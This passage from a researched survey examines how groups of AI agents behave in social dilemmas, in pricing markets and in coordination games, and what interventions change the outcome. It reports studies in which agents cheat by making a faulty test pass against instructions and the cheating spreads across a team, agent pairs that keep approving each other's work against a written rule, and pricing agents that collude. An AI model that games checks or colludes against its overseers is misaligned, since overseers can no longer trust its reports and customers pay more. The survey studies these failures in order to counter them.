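Groups of Claude Opus 4.6 agents collapsed the lake in the first round of every run and averaged 1.15 fish over ten rounds. GPT-5.2 agents averaged 1.12. Llama agents usually caught about 2 each and never collapsed the lake. They averaged 2.05, the best of the three, although they left a third of the safe catch in the water. A lone Claude agent among four Llama agents took some of what they left and averaged 3.58. Large groups also overused the common pool in Willis and colleagues' simulation, where depletion was permanent, so the problem persists in newer models.

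### Defecting at the same moment

Anthropic observed another kind of failure when agents that could talk to one another played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply lowered their rewards.

With the payoffs that Payne and Alloui-Cros used, an agent expects 5 points in a round instead of 3 if it plans to defect just before its partner does. If the partner is a copy that makes the same plan, both get 1. This reasoning would have worked against a slower opponent, but it fails here because both agents reason equally fast.

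Anthropic presents this as an example of how similar agents built on the same model are. The payoffs could also explain it, since any selfish agent has reason to defect when it expects the game to end. Anthropic gives no figures and does not say when the agents defected. Testing a group of agents built on different models would help separate the explanations. If they also defected in the same round, the game would be a more likely cause than a shared model.

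### Cheating that spreads through a team

Agents can also damage a shared project by taking the easiest route to a passing grade. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, meaning their designs and predictions were fixed in advance, with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

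Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a file with their teammates' code from the previous round, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheat gave limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, also cheated. In another, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater. A chat message from an honest agent pointing out the faulty test and the rule worked well when nobody had accepted the cheat, with 20% of agents cheating, but 82% cheated after an acceptance.

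The effect also carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of second problems in the same conversation, even though the new file was empty, compared with 32% for agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap was smaller, at 39% versus 32%.

### Reward or imitation

Cheating brought these agents no points, but they could get their work accepted. Vaid's experiments vary this incentive and the example separately, which makes it possible to compare them:

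| | No word about acceptance | Acceptance mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| **No cheat in view** | 4 of 68 (6%) | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| **A teammate's cheat in view** | 54 of 84 (64%) | 81 of 84 (96%) |

Agents in the top right cell read only a sentence saying that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. They had no example to copy, so the increase in cheating from 6% to 44% comes from the incentive, or from reading the sentence as permission. Agents in the bottom left cell saw an example of cheating with no sign that it had succeeded, and most of them still cheated. The example therefore had its own effect, which was larger than the sentence's effect in these experiments. The four cells come from three experiments, so the exact sizes of the effects are less certain than their order.

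Seeing a cheat can influence an agent by showing what others do or by showing how to cheat. Showing single agents working cheat code with no named author raised cheating from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the code to a teammate whose work had been accepted made no difference. This favours the second explanation, although the code had a much weaker effect than real teammates' entries did in later experiments. Every cheater in the single-agent experiment wrote original code instead of pasting in the example.

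In another test, learning that honest work fails had an effect like that of a reward for cheating, even though the agents had no example of cheating to copy. When agents saw six honest teammates whose code had failed, 14% cheated, compared with none of those that saw an empty file.

In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so whether a cheat spreads depends heavily on the task.

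How often agents cheat also depends on the model. A single accepted cheat in the file raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and with an accepted cheat in view, its agents reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This may not hold for other Claude models or other tasks. Vaid notes that Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found Claude Opus 4.7 copying teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

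### The case for expecting the same choice

Similarity can also help a group out of a dilemma. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the best-known argument for this in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Applied to the common pot, his argument is that the four agents are in identical positions, so if they all reason correctly and the problem has one right answer, they will all reach it. Either all give and earn 16 each, or all keep and earn 10 each, so an agent that understands this should give. Hofstadter called such reasoning superrational.

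The agents don't have to be perfectly alike. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, suppose that when one agent considers changing its strategy, each of the others makes the same change with probability b. Start from a group in which nobody gives. An agent that gives one unit loses that unit, gets back 0.4, and expects another 0.4 from each of the three others with probability b. Giving is worthwhile if

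0.4 × (1 + 3b) > 1

which holds when b is above 0.5. With b at 0, this reasoning gives the Nash equilibrium, in which everyone keeps, and with b at 1, it gives Hofstadter's answer. For n agents and a multiplier α, the threshold is (n − α)/(α(n − 1)). With a multiplier of 1.6, it rises only to about 0.62 for 64 agents, although each then gets back just 0.025 of every unit it gives.

### The objection that similarity is not a cause

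The main objection is that one agent's choice does not change what the others do. In the table of payoffs for the common pot, the others' choices determine the row, and keeping earns 6 more than giving in every row. An agent that gives because its partners resemble it therefore earns 6 less without moving to a better row.

Philosophers know this as a dispute between two theories of rational choice. Causal decision theory tells an agent to judge an action by its effects. Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the action it would be most pleased to learn it had taken, which includes considering what the choice reveals about others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a prisoner's dilemma between two identical copies of an AI agent. A causal reasoner defects because its choice does not affect its copy's.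 An evidential reasoner cooperates because its own cooperation is a sure sign that the copy cooperates too.

Four evidential copies each earn 16 from the common pot, while four causal copies each earn 10. A causal theorist can accept this and point out that one causal agent among three evidential ones would earn 22 if they mistook it for an evidential agent. The case for evidential reasoning is most persuasive for exact copies with identical inputs, because they must all make the same choice. It is weaker when the only evidence is that two agents have usually agreed before, since they may differ on this question.

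Similarity also doesn't determine which choice the agents will share. Claude Haiku 4.5, told that its partner reasoned exactly as it did, predicted that both would see that defection was dominant and therefore defect. That prediction is just as consistent with perfect similarity as Hofstadter's. An agent reaches Haiku's prediction if it first works out the best action and then assumes that its partner agrees, and Hofstadter's if it compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection from the start.

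### Models told how similar their partner is

Without any information about similarity, current models mostly act as the causal theory recommends. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar their partner's decision-making was to their own, using figures that included 0%, 10% and 100%. Their prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the data-service game, 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, so the threshold for b is again 0.5.

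Six models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, always defected when told that the similarity was 0% and always cooperated when told it was 100%. Most of them switched between 50% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, but never at 100%. Each figure comes from only ten answers.

The models mostly gave selfish reasons in writing. They seldom mentioned the group's total payoff, but often calculated that cooperating would earn them more if their partner was likely to do the same. Raising the benefits of cooperation, which lowers the threshold to 0.2 or 0.1, also made Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma 4 cooperate at much lower levels of similarity. These models therefore responded to the payoffs, but with a different idea of what their own choice implied.

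Cooperation was weaker in a three-player public-goods game. Claude stopped contributing, and DeepSeek and Gemma never contributed more than 42% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest this is because two partners are less likely to both follow than a single partner is to follow. But the payoff depends only on the expected number of partners who follow, and their formula puts the threshold at 0.5 in both games, so the theory does not account for the drop.

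Cuhel, Za and Panos found in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that cooperation across seven frontier models was as high with a stranger as with a copy, when the partner's choices were expected to match the model's own. This suggests that the models were responding to predicted behaviour rather than favouring their own kind.

Kundu and colleagues told some models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or dice rolls. Gemini and Claude still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma mostly recognised the scores as noise, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. An agent that wants to exploit others could therefore gain by claiming to resemble them.

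Similarity scores based on the models' real behaviour had mixed results. One score measured how often two models gave the same answers to very hard academic questions. Agreement was low, and the models almost always defected. When the models instead read each other's answers and reasoning on the same questions and judged the similarity themselves, they gave higher scores and cooperated much more. Their average payoff rose from 1.02 to 1.62, although they were no more alike than before.

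### Learning that a partner is similar

Agents may also work out for themselves that others resemble them. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on large pretrained models consistently reached stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas when they planned optimally. The agents inferred similarity from earlier rounds with a partner, or from how they and their partner had each played against the same scripted characters.

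A standard agent predicts its surroundings and treats its own choice as a free input, whereas an "embedded" agent also predicts its own future actions, because it regards itself as part of the world and isn't certain what it will decide. If past rounds suggest that its partner behaves as it does, the embedded agent raises its estimate that the partner will cooperate when it plans to cooperate itself, and lowers that estimate when it plans to defect.

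In an embedded equilibrium, every agent's strategy is the best one given the real similarities between the agents. The 2025 paper by Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues also defines a subjective version, in which each strategy need only be best given what the agent believes about those similarities. It proves that embedded agents come close to the subjective version, provided that the truth is among the possibilities they consider from the start. An agent can still have wrong beliefs about actions it never takes. For example, an agent that always cooperates may never find out that its partner would have cooperated regardless.

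Unlike the threats that hold up prices in a repeated market, this kind of cooperation can work in a single final round, but it could harm outsiders in the same way. Suppose the two sellers from the earlier example can charge only 4 or 6, and both charge 4, earning 32 each. A seller that raises its price earns 24 if its rival stays at 4 and 36 if the rival follows. It expects to gain if it believes the probability that its rival will follow is above two-thirds. Two sellers that run the same model could both decide to raise their prices without exchanging messages or fearing retaliation, and their customers would pay more.

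## What changes the outcome: payoffs, rules, diversity and randomness

Similarity can lead agents to cooperate, but people who run a market or a shared system can usually influence agents more directly by changing the payoffs, enforcing rules, varying the agents or sending them signals. An approach that works in one kind of game can do harm in another.

### Paying agents to give

In the common-pot game, a reward of more than 0.6 for each contributed unit makes giving the best choice whatever the others do. If all four agents give their 10 units, the group's total payoff rises by 24, from 40 to 64, but an outside sponsor would have to pay more than 24 in rewards. With 64 agents, the reward has to exceed 0.975 per unit, although each unit still adds only 0.6 to the group's total.

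The agents could instead pay for the rewards themselves. With a reward of 0.7 per unit and a fixed fee of 7 per agent, an agent that gives everything ends up with 16 + 7 − 7 = 16, compared with 10 if nobody gives. At this reward, the fee has to be fixed in advance. If the agents split the actual bill equally, each unit an agent gives raises its share of the bill by a quarter of the reward, so the reward has to be above 0.8.

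A fine of more than 0.6 for each unit kept creates the same incentive, and nobody pays it once everyone gives. But someone needs the power to collect it, and agents may leave the group if they can.

Both methods require someone to observe what each agent does. If an observer notices only half of the contributions, the reward must exceed 1.2 for each unit noticed. An observer who sees only the total could pay every agent a bonus of more than 6 when the pot is full. Giving everything is then an equilibrium, but so is keeping everything, because an agent that gives alone gets no bonus. The bonus turns the dilemma into a kind of stag hunt, in which agents can still end up keeping everything.

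### A practice that outlasts its reward

Removing a reward does not always undo the behaviour it produced. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) studied pairs of language-model agents that checked each other's work. Each agent tested some code, and its partner decided whether to approve the result. The rule allowed approval only after the partner had read the complete test log, but the log was always too long for the agents' 200-character messages, so the only way to follow the rule was to reject everything. But a correct verdict earned 10 points, so approving usually earned points.

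Cahyono counted it as collusion when both agents approved in the same round. Once a pair had done this twice, he saved its history and resumed it under different conditions, with 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows how often both agents then approved:

| Condition | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reward continues** | 83% | 100% | 100% |
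| **Reward stops, agents not told** | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| **Reward stops, agents told** | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| **Unexplained 10-point penalty for approving** | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| **Penalty with a message naming the violation** | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| **Reward stops, both memories erased** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Separate pairs that never had a reward** | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The reward started the practice, since pairs without one never adopted it. After the reward stopped, neither approving nor rejecting earned anything. The agents mostly continued what had worked before, even though it broke a written rule. Someone who saw only this stage could not tell from the payoffs why the agents behaved alike.

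The penalty is a weaker test of the payoffs than it seems. If it cancelled the 10 points for a correct verdict, approving good work earned nothing, the same as rejecting it. The experiment therefore shows that a practice can survive without support from the payoffs. A penalty large enough to make approving good work score clearly worse than rejecting it might still have ended the practice.

In another test, Cahyono cut off the agents' histories before the first joint approval and changed the rule to allow approval based on a summary. The agents' records consisted mostly of rejections, yet 88 of their first 90 verdicts were approvals, so repeating past verdicts does not by itself explain the result.

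When one agent was replaced and there was no reward, the newcomer never approved, but its experienced partner still approved in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward stayed in place and the newcomer ran a different model, the practice returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, compared with 38 of 90 when both agents were new. In these runs, the payoffs led different models to the same behaviour, and an experienced partner sped this up.

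The most reliable remedy was to make the rule possible to follow. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, agents that had been colluding approved the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases. These results come from one kind of task and from pairs that had begun to collude within ten rounds, so they may overstate how persistent collusion is. Cahyono also tried a pricing game, but new agents had no habit of competing, so he could not tell whether collusion had persisted or was ordinary behaviour.

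### Prohibitions and fines

A written prohibition is easier to implement than a reward, but agents may ignore it. *Institutional AI* compared a prohibition to enforcement in a market where two firms each chose how much of two goods to produce. The firms could raise their profits by dividing the market, with each leaving one good to the other. The researchers scored market division from 0 (no sign) to 4 (severe).

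They tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each against a copy of itself and against the other two. In one version, the prompt forbade collusion. In another, a program monitored the firms' output and responded to signs of division with warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, and finally suspension. Firms could return to good standing by competing again.

| | No governance | Prohibition in the prompt | Enforcement |
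|---|---|---|---|
| **Average score, same model** | 2.98 | 2.91 | 1.84 |
| **Average score, different providers** | 3.22 | 3.13 | 1.80 |
| **Severe division, all runs** | 50% | 44% | 6% |

Only enforcement reduced collusion reliably, and it worked about as well for mixed pairs as for pairs of copies. The prohibition lowered the score of paired Grok agents from 3.20 to 2.40 but raised that of paired GPT-5 Mini agents from 2.93 to 3.60. In Keppo and colleagues' pricing game, however, GPT-5 Mini did respond to instructions to avoid collusion. A prohibition's effect therefore seems to depend on the game and the wording as well as the model.

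*Institutional AI* gives a simple condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ

Here p is the probability that the monitor detects collusion and acts on it, S is the expected loss from the penalty, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding for one round. In the earlier pricing example, each seller earns 36 at the high price and 32 at the competitive price, so Δπ is 4. If the monitor checks every round and has a 25% chance of catching the sellers each time, the penalty has to be at least 16. If it has a 25% chance of catching them only once in ten rounds, the extra profit at stake is 40, so the penalty has to be at least 160.

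A weakness of the experiment is that its collusion score used the same measures as the monitoring program, which looked at how concentrated each market was and how far each firm specialised. The firms received a notice every round about what the program monitored, so they could have lowered their score by spreading their output across both goods without giving customers a much better deal. Total profits did fall by 16%, but fines probably account for part of that.

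The enforced version also gave agents regular feedback, which the simple prohibition did not, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of the feedback. The threat of penalties alone was not enough to prevent violations, since the program issued 427 fines in 90 runs.

### Choosing which sellers customers see

An online marketplace can change sellers' incentives without having to prove that they collude. Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied rules that give sellers who cut prices more exposure to customers.

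The simpler rule shows customers only the cheapest sellers. Suppose two sellers have no costs, the platform shows one of them, and that seller sells 12 − p units at price p. The most profitable price is 6, which earns 36. If both charge 6, the platform picks one at random, so each earns 18 on average. A seller that charges slightly less earns almost the whole 36 for one round, but its rival can respond by charging nothing from then on. If sellers discount each future round's profit by a factor δ, keeping the price at 6 is worthwhile when 18/(1 − δ) ≥ 36, so sellers patient enough to have a δ of at least 0.5 can still collude.

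The stronger rule makes a price cut harder to punish. The seller on display keeps its place unless it raises its price or a rival undercuts it by more than a set margin. If the margin is 2, a seller can cut its price slightly to win the display, then lower it to 2 and earn 20 in every later round. Its rival would have to charge less than zero to displace it. Since 20 is more than the 18 it would earn by colluding, even the most patient seller gains by cutting its price. In theory, prices then fall to cost.

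Showing fewer sellers also reduces customers' choice. The working-paper version of Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2020) reports simulations with two Q-learners in which the simpler rule always showed one seller. When the products were quite different, this lowered prices by about 7%, but customers still lost about 7% of their surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay. When the products were close substitutes, prices fell by 8% and customers' surplus rose by 35%. The stronger rule sometimes raised surplus by more than 75%.

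The published version concludes that the best results may require rules that depend on sellers' past behaviour and treat them unequally. Such rules stop algorithms from taking turns being displayed and sharing the profit, but can protect an established seller from a newcomer that is only slightly cheaper. A platform may have little reason to adopt these rules if lower prices reduce its fees. The simulations used Q-learners, and language models could respond differently.

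### What competition law covers

Antitrust law generally requires an agreement between sellers, as Lee notes, but prices may stay high without one. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Sellers don't break that section merely by charging similar prices when each separately keeps its prices high because it expects the other to do so.

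European Union law is similar but somewhat broader in wording, since Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements. In *Suiker Unie* (1975), the EU's Court of Justice held that firms may adapt intelligently to what competitors do or are likely to do, but may not make contact to influence each other's conduct or reveal their plans. Pricing agents that email one another about a minimum price would be easier to bring under this rule than agents that only watch public prices.

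The best-known US case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Fortune (2025) reports that critics accused RealPage of using confidential data to help landlords track one another and push up rents. The Justice Department sued the company in 2024 and settled in November 2025. According to National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, the software may no longer use competitors' confidential data to calculate rents, and any such data used for training must be at least 12 months old. RealPage also has to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

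A federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not admit wrongdoing. According to the US Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025), the parties settled without a trial or a ruling on any issue of fact or law, so the case did not decide whether the software had broken the law. The case also concerned sharing confidential information, so it leaves open what happens when independent agents reach high prices using only public information.

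Related cases continue. A court approved a separate settlement with renters in November (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Several states argue that the federal deal does not end their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In the District of Columbia's case, a judge cancelled a March 2027 trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

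Keppo and colleagues found that unequal access to data lowers prices, and they see this as support for the government's theory in the RealPage case. The match is imperfect because they withheld the rival's past prices from only one seller, while the settlement restricts what the software can use for every landlord. Restricting data may also not be enough if the sellers share a model. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses how two sellers that delegate pricing to the same pretrained model can end up colluding because of the model's bias.

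It is also unclear whom a court should hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, the seller that held prices up earned less than those that followed it. Lee points out that if a law assigns liability by conduct, a penalty aimed at the price leader would miss the sellers that profited most.

### Rewarding rare choices

Agents can do well by every usual measure and still be dangerously alike. If every self-driving car keeps left, they all earn the highest possible payoff and none gains by switching. But an attacker who finds a way to exploit cars that keep left can exploit all of them. *The Clone Game* argues on similar grounds that developers should test groups of agents as well as single ones. Its measure of similarity, the collision rate, corresponds to the agreement rate used earlier.

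The paper proposes a variant of multiplicative weights, the learning rule that produced the cycles on two servers. The variant adds a bonus for actions that are rare in the population and gives each agent a private niche. In six simple games, the average collision rate fell from 0.569 to 0.430, and attacks succeeded 47% of the time instead of 61%. The agents kept 94% of the welfare they had achieved with the standard rule.

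Whether it is worth giving up 6% of welfare depends on how likely an attack is and how much damage it would do. Results can also differ greatly among the six games behind that average. Suppose drivers earn 1 for matching, and each receives a bonus of λ times the share of drivers who do the opposite. If 90% keep left, keeping left earns 0.9 + 0.1λ and keeping right earns 0.1 + 0.9λ. When λ is above 1, keeping right earns more, so the bonus has turned a coordination game into a crowding game in which cars will crash.

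In a crowding game, the payoffs already reward rare choices, so an extra bonus may be unnecessary. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) found that competition alone was enough to make learners specialise, and that a bonus for staying in a preferred niche only sped this up. Agents may still not specialise quickly enough, as happened with the language models that crowded onto one server.

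Diversity can also help in social dilemmas. In *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026), selfish agents that learned at different speeds sustained nearly optimal cooperation. The different speeds kept strategies varied long enough for agents that returned cooperation to succeed, but could not create cooperation-returning strategies if none existed at the start.

More variety among agents does not always improve the outcome. Johnson's diverse agents overloaded a very scarce resource more often than his simplest population did, and mixing models did not reliably make Lee's markets more competitive.

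### A traffic light for agents

Independent random choices let agents differ only some of the time. The game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that a shared source of chance can do better by telling each agent what to do. In a correlated equilibrium, a device picks a combination of actions at random and tells each agent only its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying. If P(a, b) is the probability that the device picks actions a and b, the first agent's condition is

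Σ_b P(a, b) [u₁(a, b) − u₁(a′, b)] ≥ 0

for every recommended action a and every alternative a′. The second agent has a matching condition.

A traffic light is an example. Suppose two drivers reach a crossing and face the hawk-dove payoffs, with going as hawk and waiting as dove. The light shows green to one driver and red to the other, with equal chances. A driver who sees red knows the other has green, so waiting earns 0 and going would earn −1. A driver who sees green earns 2 by going and would earn 1 by waiting. Both therefore obey the light, and each averages 1, compared with 0.5 when they choose independently in the mixed equilibrium.

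The traffic light works because it shows the drivers different signals. If both saw green, each would know that the other was about to go, and obeying would no longer be a best response. Identical programs that received the same signal would either both go or both wait. A public message such as "north–south traffic goes first" can still work if the agents have different roles, because each driver can work out a different instruction from it. Copies with no names, positions or other differences would all work out the same instruction.

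The same applies to the nine jobs and two servers. Distinct random numbers helped some models split between the servers, but a coordinator that assigned each job to a server would get the maximum of eight jobs done every time. This requires the coordinator to know how many jobs there are and the agents to follow its instructions.

When agents need to match, they should all receive the same instruction, such as "keep left". In a one-round social dilemma, no signal helps, because each agent gets a higher payoff from flooding the data service, whatever instruction the other agent receives. Signals can also help rival sellers collude at buyers' expense. A pricing service can recommend which price they should charge or whose turn it is to sell, and if the sellers meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can make them comply.

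Agents can sometimes learn correlated behaviour without an outside device to coordinate them. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2000 that if agents shift towards actions they regret not having taken, the long-run record of their play approaches the set of correlated equilibria in any finite game. In Shapley's version of rock, paper, scissors, one such equilibrium gives equal probability to the six combinations in which the agents choose different actions. Each agent then earns 1.5 on average, compared with 1 in the only Nash equilibrium. The agents may keep changing their actions even as the record approaches the set, and the result does not guarantee that they will reach a good equilibrium.

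### Matching the intervention to the game

The last row of the table separates repeated pricing from other social dilemmas, because there the sellers' cooperation harms their customers.

| Payoff shape | What can help | What can backfire |
|---|---|---|
| **Coordination game** | One rule or public signal for everyone | Large bonuses for rare choices; different instructions for different agents; independent random choices |
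| **Crowding game** | Assigned roles; signals that differ between agents; independent random choices if no coordinator exists | The same signal for identical agents; more diversity when the resource is very scarce |
| **Social dilemma** | Rewards or fines for each agent's own action; rules that agents can actually follow | A group bonus that pays only if everyone contributes; replacing one agent while the bad incentive remains |
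| **Repeated pricing** | Enforced penalties; limits on shared confidential data; display rules that protect price cuts | Relying on a prohibition in the prompt; showing only the cheapest seller when products differ; shared price recommendations |
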